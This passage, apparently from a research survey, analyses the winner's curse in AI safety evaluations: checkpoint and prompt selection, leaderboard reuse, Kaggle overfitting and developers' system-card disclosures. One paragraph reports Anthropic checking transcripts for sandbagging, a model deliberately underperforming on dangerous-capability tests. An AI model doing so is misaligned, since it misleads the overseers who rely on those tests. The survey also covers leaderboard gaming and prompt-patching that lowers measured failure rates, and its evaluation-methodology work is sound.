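The likelihood calculation also gives the checkpoint the correct earlier tokens at every step. When a checkpoint writes its own answer, one early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong. Conversely, a correct solution worded differently from the reference can have a low likelihood and still count as correct.

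The log score is still a proper scoring rule, but here it scores predictions of the reference text. To forecast failures, a developer has to apply it to the probability of a failure. A checkpoint could assign a high probability to the exact words of a reference refusal and still begin a harmful answer more often than another checkpoint does. A developer choosing a checkpoint for safety should therefore look at what the checkpoints write.

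### Choosing among prompts

Zhang and colleagues measured the same bias in the search for a good prompt, where the candidates are different instructions and worked examples for one fixed model. They simulated candidates of exactly equal quality, with a true accuracy of about 60%, and tested them on 500 items. Because some items were harder than others for every candidate, the scores of any two had a correlation of about 0.23. The formula from the normal approximation predicts the simulated optimism well:

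| Candidates | Simulated optimism, in points | Formula, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

In a related simulation with 50 equally good candidates, the usual 95% interval around the winner's score contained the true accuracy only 49% of the time, and whenever it missed, the whole interval was above the true accuracy. When two developers had equally good candidates but one reported the best of 50 and the other the best of 3, the first appeared better 94% of the time.

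Their remedy, SIREN, starts after the search has ended. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates, takes a set of questions that the search didn't use, and splits those questions in half at random, ten times in the main experiments. In each split, the scores on the first half determine a weight for every candidate, and the developer uses these weights to average the candidates' scores on the second half. The published estimate is the average over the ten splits.

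Soft selection gives a candidate with score s a weight proportional to exp(s/h). A smaller h concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring candidates. This is equivalent to choosing one candidate at random, with better ones more likely to be chosen.

SIREN uses a multiplier bootstrap to get an interval. Each question can affect the estimate through the weights and through the scores on the second half. The method estimates each question's total contribution, subtracts the average, multiplies each result by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and averages the products. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with a fresh sample of questions. The bootstrap took about a fortieth of the time needed to resample the questions and redo every split.

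None of this undoes the search that produced the shortlist. The guarantees apply to the frozen candidates and the chosen weighting rule.

### How far the winner's score was too high

Zhang and colleagues then tested eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used two search programs and four search budgets, which gave 176 combinations of model, subject, program and budget. On mathematics, the winner's score on the questions used to select it exceeded their reference value by an average of 3.1 points with one program and 1.4 with the other. The corresponding averages on law were 1.9 and 1.0 points, and the average over all 176 combinations was 1.85.

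Only part of this is optimism, because the reference value is the performance of the soft rule. Zhang and colleagues set h to 1 and measured scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so the weights are almost equal. A candidate with 40% accuracy gets only about 10% more weight than one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and a winner that is truly better than average would beat it even without luck.

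Another of their comparisons helps separate the two. They chose the single best candidate on half the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged over several splits. This estimate, which contains no selection luck, was about 1.0 points above the same reference. The remaining 0.8 points of the 1.85 are therefore mostly the effect of reusing the questions, though they may include a small real advantage from choosing on all the questions instead of half.

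In a later analysis, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target and found that the winner's score was only 0.22 points too high. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 0.8, because the analysis redraws samples from the observed questions and treats a candidate's average score on all of them as its true performance. The winner's observed score is then correct by definition, so the analysis can't show how much that score would fall on new questions.

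The choice of target also affects how harmful the winner's score appears. Judged against the soft reference, the winner's score correctly indicated whether the search had improved on the default instructions in 109 of 176 cases, and SIREN did so in 167. When Zhang and colleagues judged each method against its own target, both were correct in 165.

### What a soft selection rule estimates

The earlier pair of checkpoints has true failure rates of 4% and 6%, so their safety scores are 0.96 and 0.94 on the scale from 0 to 1. With h = 1, the soft rule gives the safer checkpoint a weight of 50.5%. The rule's average failure rate is therefore 5.0%, compared with 4.4% for a laboratory that picks the better checkpoint four times in five. The 5.0% may be an accurate estimate of the soft rule's performance, but it isn't an estimate of the released checkpoint's safety.

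Zhang and colleagues have a good reason to accept this. When two candidates are close, one or two questions can change which of them wins. Under hard selection, which gives the winner all the weight, the bootstrap misses this variation. In simulations with two candidates, nominal 95% intervals contained the target as little as 89.8% of the time under hard selection, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% under soft selection. Hard selection did worst when the gap between the candidates was large enough for a wrong choice to matter but small enough for wrong choices to be common. When the candidates were identical, it did nearly as well as soft selection.

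A smaller h makes the soft rule closer to ordinary selection but also brings back this problem. In two experiments with one model on law questions, the soft rule was 0.35 and 0.80 points less accurate than the single candidate returned by the search, though the experiments were too small to estimate the difference precisely. SIREN suits a laboratory that wants to compare search procedures. For one released checkpoint, a plain reporting set estimates the right quantity and is easier to explain.

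### How safety scores vary between seeds

Chang and Zhang and their colleagues measured accuracy in their experiments. Several recent studies measured how much safety scores vary, but none of those discussed here chose a checkpoint on some safety prompts and tested it on others. They therefore don't measure selection optimism, but they help to estimate K, ρ and the amount of noise.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful content. They trained each setup with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the training data, which gave 150 checkpoints across all setups. They tested the checkpoints on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and used another model to judge whether each response fulfilled the request.

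In the most extreme case, two training runs that differed only in their seed produced models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. If five checkpoints were equally safe and failed independently, the gap between the highest and lowest rates would average about 4.6 points on 440 prompts. If their failures were correlated at ρ = 0.8, it would average about 2.1 points. The nine-point gap therefore suggests that some seeds produce less safe models. But it was the widest of about twenty such comparisons, so it overstates the typical gap.

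In tests where the model chose its words partly at random, results varied even between runs of the same checkpoint. Fraser and colleagues thought the variation was large enough that a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's conclusion.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) found much smaller differences between two seeds. On 120 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, with five responses to each, their toxicity rates differed by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Two seeds can easily have similar rates by chance, so this is weak evidence that the variation is small in general.

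Training with several seeds also increases K. A developer who chooses one of five checkpoints from a single run has K = 5, but one who trains with five seeds and keeps the safest checkpoint overall has K = 25. Checkpoints from different seeds share less training history, so their scores are probably less correlated. The larger K and the lower correlation both increase the optimism, but real differences between seeds make the winner's lead depend less on luck.

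### How much one model disagrees with itself

The most useful data on noise come from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), which tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. The temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once.

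That range includes changes in temperature. At a fixed temperature of 1.0, between 13% and 24% of requests got different labels across the five seeds. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still did, because of small differences in the computer's arithmetic and inconsistent judging.

Larsen's figures can be used to estimate the noise between checkpoints with identical weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the most label changes at temperature 1.0, they imply that two runs get different labels on about 12% of requests at that temperature and about 2.6% at temperature zero. By the earlier formula based on how often two checkpoints disagree, the lowest failure rate among 20 identical copies of this model on 876 prompts would be too low by about 1.5 percentage points at temperature 1.0 and 0.7 at temperature zero. The real bias would be somewhat smaller, since some label changes are between partial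 help and full compliance, and a test might count both as failures.

The same numbers imply a limit on ρ. About 21% of the model's responses were not full refusals. If each of those counts as a failure, two runs of identical weights have a correlation of at least about 0.6 at temperature 1.0 and 0.9 at temperature zero. Two different checkpoints would usually be less correlated than two runs of the same one, so ρ = 0.8 may be too high for a chatbot that samples at a high temperature, unless the developer averages several answers to each prompt.

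The noise also depends on the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses to a request had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. For evaluation sets of the same size, luck affects the choice of checkpoint more when many of the requests are borderline than when they are clear-cut.

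### Trends in training and mistakes by the judge

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks. They fine-tuned four models on five datasets, with four training settings and five epochs each. A developer choosing among all the settings and epochs for one model and task would have 20 candidates, as in the running example.

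Safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then improved. The final checkpoints of both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as the original model. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, the harmfulness rate instead kept rising or stayed high with further training. So the last checkpoint isn't always the safest, and the finding that it is hard to beat on accuracy may not apply to safety. Where safety changes steadily during training, the checkpoints aren't equally safe, so the bias should be smaller.

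Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found large changes in measured harmfulness that had little to do with safety. Models trained to answer multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions sometimes replied to unsafe requests with a single letter or word, and the judge model labelled many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. On other data, a second judge that looked only for refusals led to different conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning.

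Judging errors of this kind can determine which checkpoint is chosen. If a judge misses one style of harmful answer, a checkpoint that often produces answers in that style will get a low failure rate and may be chosen because of it. Splitting the prompts wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same judge would make it on both halves.

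## Evidence from competitions and leaderboards that reuse one test set

Machine-learning competitions have a much longer record of test-set reuse than safety evaluations. Hundreds of teams submit models, see their scores on the same test set, and adjust their next submissions. The errors from this adaptive reuse were small in most competitions that researchers have examined, although in theory they can be very large.

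### How random guesses can score 61%

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a leaderboard that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose a competition scores submissions on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. A participant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, discards every list that scores below 50%, and submits a final list that gives, for each label, the majority answer among the 500 or so remaining lists.

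The surviving lists are right on about 50.6% of the hidden labels, purely by luck. That advantage is negligible in a single list, but a majority vote of 500 of them gets about 61% of the hidden labels right. On new labels, the vote would still be right half the time. Submitting only the luckiest list would have scored about 52.6%.

For k submissions and n labels, the attack inflates the score by about 0.225 × √(k/n), as long as the result is small. Choosing the best of k fixed candidates inflates the score only in proportion to √(log k). The difference comes from the number of possible final submissions that the union bound has to cover. With 1,000 fixed candidates, there are 1,000. In the attack, the final submission depends on which of the 1,000 lists passed, so there are 2^1000. The logarithm of 2^1000 is 100 times the logarithm of 1,000, so the margin of error is ten times as wide.

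This can happen without anyone cheating. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who builds a classifier in a common way. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 noise variables and a random label. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. About 500 of the 10,000 variables should pass that check by chance. A simple vote of 500 variables scored more than 63% on the test set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

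### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a defense called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can consult the test set, or holdout, only through a program:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The program calculates it on both sets and compares the gap with a threshold, to which it adds random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, the program returns the training-set figure. The analyst learns only that the two figures are close.
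4. If the gap is above the threshold, the program returns the holdout figure with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise limits each test item's influence on the answers, so the analyst can't tailor a model to particular items. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the holdout's size, provided the number of answers that count against the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the pure-noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. In a second experiment, where 20 variables carried a real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

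The method is poorly suited to measuring low failure rates. The threshold in these experiments was 0.04, so a reported accuracy could be off by four percentage points, nearly as much as the whole failure rate in the common-failure example. To formally guarantee an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, for 20 questions and a budget of one, the theorem's constants require more than 100 million test items. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend those constants for direct use.

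Their second method, SparseValidate, is easier to adapt. It answers only yes-or-no questions about the holdout and limits how many times one of the two answers can occur. This keeps the number of possible answer histories small, so the union bound has few cases to cover. Suppose a developer can ask only whether a checkpoint's measured failure rate is below a fixed limit, and must stop at the first pass. Before each attempt, the only possible history is that every earlier checkpoint failed, so the checkpoints the developer tries are in effect a fixed list. Twenty attempts would then need the same Bonferroni correction as twenty checkpoints saved in advance, even if the developer trained each one after learning that the last had failed. This no longer holds if the developer also sees which prompts caused the failures.

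### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defense publishes a new score only when it is clearly better than the participant's previous best. The organizer sets a step size. If a submission's error rate is lower than the published best by more than one step, the leaderboard shows the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old rate, so the participant can't tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse.

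Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of 0.01 the published figure can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This limits the number of possible sequences of published scores. A smaller step makes the scores more precise but allows more improvements, and so more chances to exploit luck. With the best step size, the worst-case error shrinks like the cube root of log(kn)/n. No method can do better than the square root of log(k)/n, even if the submissions are fixed in advance.

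The guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the test set's size. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point therefore takes about a million test items. By the same rough rule, 1,000 prompts would guarantee an error of at most ten percentage points, although actual errors may be much smaller. A participant can also defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission, because each account starts without a previous best.

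Blum and Hardt also give a practical version with no step size to choose. It publishes a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In the common-failure example with ρ = 0.8, two checkpoints disagree on about 19 of the 1,000 prompts, so a new checkpoint would need at least five fewer failures than the current best. This version is partly heuristic because it tests many submissions without correcting for their number, and its normal approximation is less accurate when errors are rare.

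In a simulated attack with 4,000 labels, the practical Ladder showed only a small bias, while a leaderboard that published every score became badly misleading. Blum and Hardt then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning contests. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few swaps in the top ten. Because the competition had shown little overfitting, this test can't show how much the Ladder helps, only that it does little harm.

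### What Kaggle's records show

Kaggle divides each test set into a public part and a private part. Participants submit predictions for the whole set but see only their score on the public part during the contest. The score on the private part stays hidden until the contest ends and decides the final ranking. In most contests the split is random, so the difference between a submission's two scores is a fair measure of overfitting to the public part.

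*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by accuracy. Apart from a few outliers, the two scores differed on average by no more than about two percentage points, and the differences were as often negative as positive. The submissions with the highest public scores sometimes showed mild overfitting, typically of less than one point.

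The Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge had 24,532 submissions and a public set of 59,657 items. Among the top tenth of submissions, public accuracy was about one point higher than private accuracy. If all the submissions had been equally good and independent, the best-of-K formula would give the winner an advantage of about 0.8 points. A single participant who used that many submissions for the random-guess attack on a yes-or-no task could have gained about 14 points. The observed gap is close to what selection alone could produce and far below what the attack could produce.

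Five of the accuracy contests had much larger gaps. In one, the split wasn't random. Another had about 4,000 test items, but these were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private set of about 200 items or fewer. Roelofs and colleagues did not count these five as examples of adaptive overfitting, and tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 items to protect against it. The five contests are still relevant to a safety team, because its own test set may be just as small or contain many variations on a few prompts.

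Averages over all submissions are also a poor guide to the winner, because most entries are far from the top and nobody selected them for their luck. Roelofs and colleagues ran more sensitive statistical tests, calculating how likely each gap between public and private accuracy would be if the data were split at random. Improbably large gaps were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern that adaptive reuse would produce. However, many submissions make similar errors, so one unlucky split can produce many improbable gaps at once.

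Contestants do sometimes tune deliberately to the public score. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) reports that in a 2014 contest to detect Higgs bosons, one team used a program to submit slightly altered parameters five times a day, the maximum allowed. The team finished first on the public leaderboard and seventh on the private one, though *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) gives its final place as eighth. The top ten were close together, so a small loss of accuracy could drop a team several places.

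Other cases are harder to interpret. *A Large Multi-Target Dataset of Common Bengali Handwritten Graphemes* (2020) describes a contest with 31,002 submissions in which some teams reached a high private score, then saw it fall as they kept tuning to the public set. It attributes much of the problem to differences between the training and test data, including character combinations that never appeared in training. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots public and private scores over time, but only for the competitions with the largest average gaps, so the plots can't show how common large gaps are. One of the two contests it examines closely, M5 Forecasting, involved predicting future sales, and conditions can change between the public and private test periods.

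### New test sets for old benchmarks

Most benchmarks have no private half of the test set, so for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark with ten categories. Researchers had reused the original test sets for almost a decade. The team followed the original procedures as closely as they could and collected 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Random sampling could explain only about one point of these drops.

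Recht and colleagues found evidence against reuse as the cause of the drop in accuracy on the new test sets. If reuse were the cause, later models should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, because they had benefited from more years of tuning on the old test set, but they lost less. Each point of improvement on the old test set came with an improvement on the new one of 1.1 points for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

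The new images were probably harder to classify. Recht and colleagues asked several people whether each candidate image showed the intended object. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet set when they used only the images that people chose most often, and 12 points lower when they matched the original set's selection rates. All the images came from the same source and had correct labels.

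The results look less reassuring as error rates, because the best CIFAR-10 classifier's rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while an older one's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. Harder images can explain both why the best classifier's error rate grew by a larger factor and why it lost fewer percentage points of accuracy. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which accuracy depends on the gap between a classifier's skill and an image's difficulty. On that model's scale, both classifiers fell by 0.45.

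This evidence can't rule out reuse as a partial cause. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have inflated all the models' scores by a similar amount, which would leave their order unchanged. To detect that, they would have needed a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first. A developer has the same problem if it checks a published failure rate by writing new prompts a year later, because a higher rate could mean that the old one was too low or that the new prompts are harder. The developer can avoid this ambiguity by splitting one pool of prompts into halves at random.

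### Estimating the winner's luck on language-model leaderboards

Recent leaderboards for language models often have only a few hundred tasks. Xu and colleagues, whose simulations of SWE-bench Verified were described earlier, also developed RULER, a method for correcting such a leaderboard using only its existing results. It uses an m-out-of-N bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a sample of m tasks from the N in the benchmark.

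SWE-bench Verified has N = 500 tasks. The program draws m = 268 of them at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every model's result on each one, which preserves the correlation between models. It takes the best score on this sample and subtracts the same model's score on all 500 tasks. The difference is how much luck raised the best score. The program averages this difference over 5,000 samples and multiplies by √(268/500), because luck affects scores more on a smaller sample than on the full benchmark.

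An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. Two equally good models may differ by a point on the full benchmark by chance, and the bootstrap treats that difference as real. The apparent leader then wins too many of the samples, so the bootstrap underestimates how much luck raised its score. Drawing fewer tasks, as the m-out-of-N bootstrap does, adds noise, which makes such small differences matter less. In simulations where the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average, correcting it with the ordinary bootstrap left a bias of 0.46 points, and the m-out-of-N version left 0.21.

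On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, two systems were tied at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues lower both to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction is the average of the corrections for first and second place. The correction for first place alone would be 1.12 points. During 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, so a system could easily have taken the lead by luck.

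Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They chose the leader on one half, applied the correction there, and compared the result with the leader's score on the other half. The table shows six of the benchmarks, with errors in percentage points.

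| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Correction on the full benchmark | Half-sample error before correction | Half-sample error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 1.96 | 0.18 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.61 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 1.50 | 2.62 | 0.23 |
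| Tau2-Bench Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 4.35 | −1.59 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 7.83 | 3.22 |

Over all 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average size of the error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. These errors are for benchmarks of half the usual size, so the uncorrected error in the full leaderboards is probably nearer 1.7 points. The correction worked well on SWE-bench Verified but removed only part of the bias on LiveBench Instruction Following. On the pooled LiveBench tasks, where one model was well ahead, it made the error larger.

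The size of the correction also depends on m, the number of tasks per sample. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues got a correction of 1.12 points with m = 268 and 1.91 points with m = 12. Of the sample sizes they tried, their default gave the smallest correction on every benchmark. Ordinary sampling error remains after the bias is removed, so in the simulations the typical error in the winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points.

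A developer with a table of every checkpoint's result on every prompt could use the same method, but it may not work when failures are rare. A checkpoint with no failures on the full set has none in any sample drawn from it. If the program always breaks ties in favor of that checkpoint, the estimated correction is zero, however many checkpoints the developer compared. An upper limit with a Bonferroni correction avoids this problem.

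RULER also takes the list of models and their answers as given, so it doesn't correct for submissions tuned to earlier scores or for variants that a company tested but never published.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could privately test many variants there and publish only the score of the one they chose. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would appear about two standard errors better than it was. Independent errors are more plausible here than for checkpoints tested on the same prompts, because each variant answers different users' questions.

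LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the paper's claims. It invited all companies to submit more models for testing and said that a company isn't being unfair to others by testing more variants. This response addresses fairness, but the winner's score could be inflated even if every company tested 27 variants.

How long the inflation lasts depends on which votes count towards the published score. Votes cast after the company has made its choice work like a reporting set. If the score also includes earlier votes, it is a pooled report, and its bias shrinks as new votes arrive. Once there are nine new votes for every old one, about a tenth of the original bias remains. The bias doesn't shrink this way on a fixed set of safety prompts, because no new data arrives.

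### Why the results differ, and where safety sets fit

The random-guess attack succeeds because it combines hundreds of tiny lucky advantages. Most teams work much less efficiently, trying one change at a time and keeping it only if the score clearly improves. Blum and Hardt point out that people who work this way are roughly following the Ladder without knowing it. Recht and colleagues offer this and the limited variety of models as possible explanations for their results, but they can't determine from their experiments which matters more. Mania and colleagues' finding that image classifiers make many of the same errors supports the limited-variety explanation. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in contests with a much wider range of models.

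Kaggle's participants also know that a hidden test set will decide the prize, so they have a reason not to optimize for the public score. A developer that publishes the score it used for selection faces no such hidden test.

The rest of the disagreement comes mostly from differences in test set size and in whose scores are examined. Kaggle's largest contests have tens or hundreds of thousands of test items, and studies of them often average over all the entries. RULER examines the winner's score on a few hundred tasks. Safety sets are closer to RULER's case. With 1,000 prompts and a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is more than three times as large as in the Allstate contest.

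Safety prompts may also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts would. If a developer writes 1,000 prompts by applying 20 jailbreak templates to 50 requests, a checkpoint that resists one template may pass all 50 prompts that use it. When Xu and colleagues treated related tasks as groups, the correction on the Telecom part of Tau2-Bench rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points. Telecom has only three groups, too few for a reliable estimate, but the increase shows how much the assumption of independent tasks can matter.

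The judging errors described earlier have a parallel in research on data-driven decisions. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied evaluations that use an estimated model to predict the results of untried decisions. They simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one, yet the usual method reported employment gains of about 60%. Splitting the data would have been enough if the only problem were random noise in plain averages, but it doesn't remove systematic errors in the scoring model.

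Reusing a test set is safer for a developer that tests its checkpoints only after training than it is in a competition, because the developer has a fixed list of similar candidates. That advantage weakens if the developer tests repeatedly on the same prompts and uses the results to decide what to train next.

Such a developer can usually read the model's answers and see which prompts failed. A Kaggle participant sees only a total score, which is why the random-guess attack needs 1,000 submissions. Suppose a checkpoint fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts, and the developer adds a filter that blocks those exact 50 prompts. The measured failure rate falls to zero after one round of testing, but the rate on new prompts is still about 5%.

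## What developers disclose about reuse in safety evaluations

To estimate how much reuse has lowered a published failure rate, a reader needs to know which checkpoint the rate describes, how many checkpoints the developer compared, and whether anyone used the same prompts to choose that checkpoint or steer its training. Developers usually state which checkpoint they tested. They are less clear about the other two, but a missing detail isn't evidence that a developer reused its prompts.

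### Which snapshot the figures describe

Anthropic, which calls its checkpoints snapshots, reports results from the final snapshot with its safeguards in its April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, unless the text says otherwise. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has the same default. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, results also come from final snapshots by default, but some are for Fable 5.1, which has safeguards, and others are for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic uses to measure the model's underlying capabilities without safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful changes in the part that contains the rule about snapshots.

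The rule doesn't cover how the developer chooses the final snapshot. The published figures have no selection bias if the developer always releases the last snapshot of a planned run, but they have the full bias if it releases the best-scoring of several. In the cards' model evaluation sections, Anthropic says it takes snapshots at various points in training, but it doesn't say how many or how it chooses the final one.

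Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of checking the model for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic searched 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from the final snapshot, two partially trained snapshots and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The check doesn't give a value for K, because it looked for a behavior and didn't rank candidates for release.

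Testing many snapshots creates optimistic bias only if someone uses the scores to choose among them. For the catastrophic risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic generally tests multiple snapshots, then bases its decision on the release candidate's capabilities and the trend leading up to it. One lucky score affects a trend less than it affects a maximum, so using early snapshots this way can make the judgment more reliable.

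Outside testers often see a different snapshot from the one in the company's own tables. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a summary about Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, but its observations date from September 23 and concern a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report (METR, 2026). Anthropic also used an earlier version of Mythos Preview to compare the model with competitors on Petri 2.0, an open-source test suite, and expected that version to be less robust than the final one. Luck in a late choice between snapshots doesn't affect such results, but they describe a model that nobody outside the testing program will use.

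### What Anthropic and OpenAI used during training

Anthropic is fairly open about testing during development. It tested Mythos Preview for alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) throughout post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It regularly ran its automated behavioral audit, in which another model probes for bad behavior. It also changed the model's training at several points, after a few dozen significant incidents during internal use.

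Anthropic says that, apart from its review of behavior during training, none of the alignment assessments in the card used the same tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs as the training. It says many also covered behavior that the training didn't directly target. This separation guards against training on the test prompts, but it doesn't rule out that the audit's scores influenced which snapshot Anthropic kept or what it trained next.

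As general policy, Anthropic uses test results to guide training. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to release, which safeguards accompany it, and what the next round of safety training and research should focus on. It also says that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built. If the same prompts also guided the new model's training, part of that improvement comes from adaptive reuse.

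Anthropic's risk reports also discuss the danger as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimize for it. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that there is little significant risk of contamination or Goodhart's law, as part of its case for trusting the alignment assessment. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview devotes about three pages to the same risk.

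The published scores are a little evidence that Anthropic didn't choose Mythos 5.1 mainly on those scores. According to Anthropic, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior in the audit. A developer that chose mainly on these scores would probably have fewer regressions. But a regression doesn't rule out selection, because the developer may have chosen the best of several checkpoints that all scored worse than earlier models.

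OpenAI also changed its training after an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. As part of stronger safeguards, it trained GPT-6 Astra before release to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. The company had also tested its earlier production safeguards retrospectively, and believes they would have prevented the incident. Replaying a known incident is a good way to check a repair, but it can't show how often the model will fail in ways nobody has seen yet.

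### Google's development and assurance evaluations

In its report on the first Gemini models, which HackerNoon reprinted, Google distinguishes more clearly between development evaluations and assurance evaluations. Development evaluations cover matters such as helpfulness, safety and factuality. A group outside the model development team runs the assurance evaluations for governance and review, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone. The assurance datasets are "strictly held-out", and only high-level insights go back to the people training the model.

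That last restriction matters as much as the held-out data, because it keeps developers from patching the particular prompts that failed. The assurance set is therefore close to a reporting set, although it loses some independence each time developers use an insight from it to change the training.

The public sees mostly the other kind of result. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), the safety table contains automated results from the development phase, as changes from the earlier Gemini 3 Flash:

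| Automated evaluation | Change from Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|
| Safety of text answers to text | −3.9% |
| Safety in several languages | −2.6% |
| Safety of text answers to images | 0% |
| Tone of refusals | +8.9% |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.8% |

These changes are in percentage points. Google DeepMind summarizes them as better safety and tone with few unjustified refusals, so the negative numbers in the first two rows evidently mean fewer violations. The card doesn't give failure rates or the number of prompts or checkpoints. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* also reports safety results from the development phase.

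A comparison with an older model can be biased even if both models answer the same prompts. Google DeepMind updates its query sets and warns against comparing the results with those in earlier cards. If a developer chooses its new checkpoint on an updated set but chose the old model before that set existed, only the new model's score benefits from selection luck. In the common-failure example with ρ = 0.8, the new model would look about 0.6 points safer than an equally safe predecessor. A drop of 3.9 points is several times larger, so selection luck alone is an unlikely explanation if the test was roughly as large as the one in the example. The card doesn't show that Google chose the checkpoint this way.

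The Gemini 3.5 Flash card describes findings from outside the development team but gives no figures for them. Specialist teams tested the model by hand and passed high-level findings to the model team. The model met the required launch thresholds for child safety, and its content safety was similar to or better than that of Gemini 3 Flash. The testers also looked beyond the strict policies, compared the model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found no "egregious concerns". The card doesn't use the term "assurance evaluation" and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the evaluation approach, so it is unclear whether this testing was the assurance evaluation or whether Google still does one.

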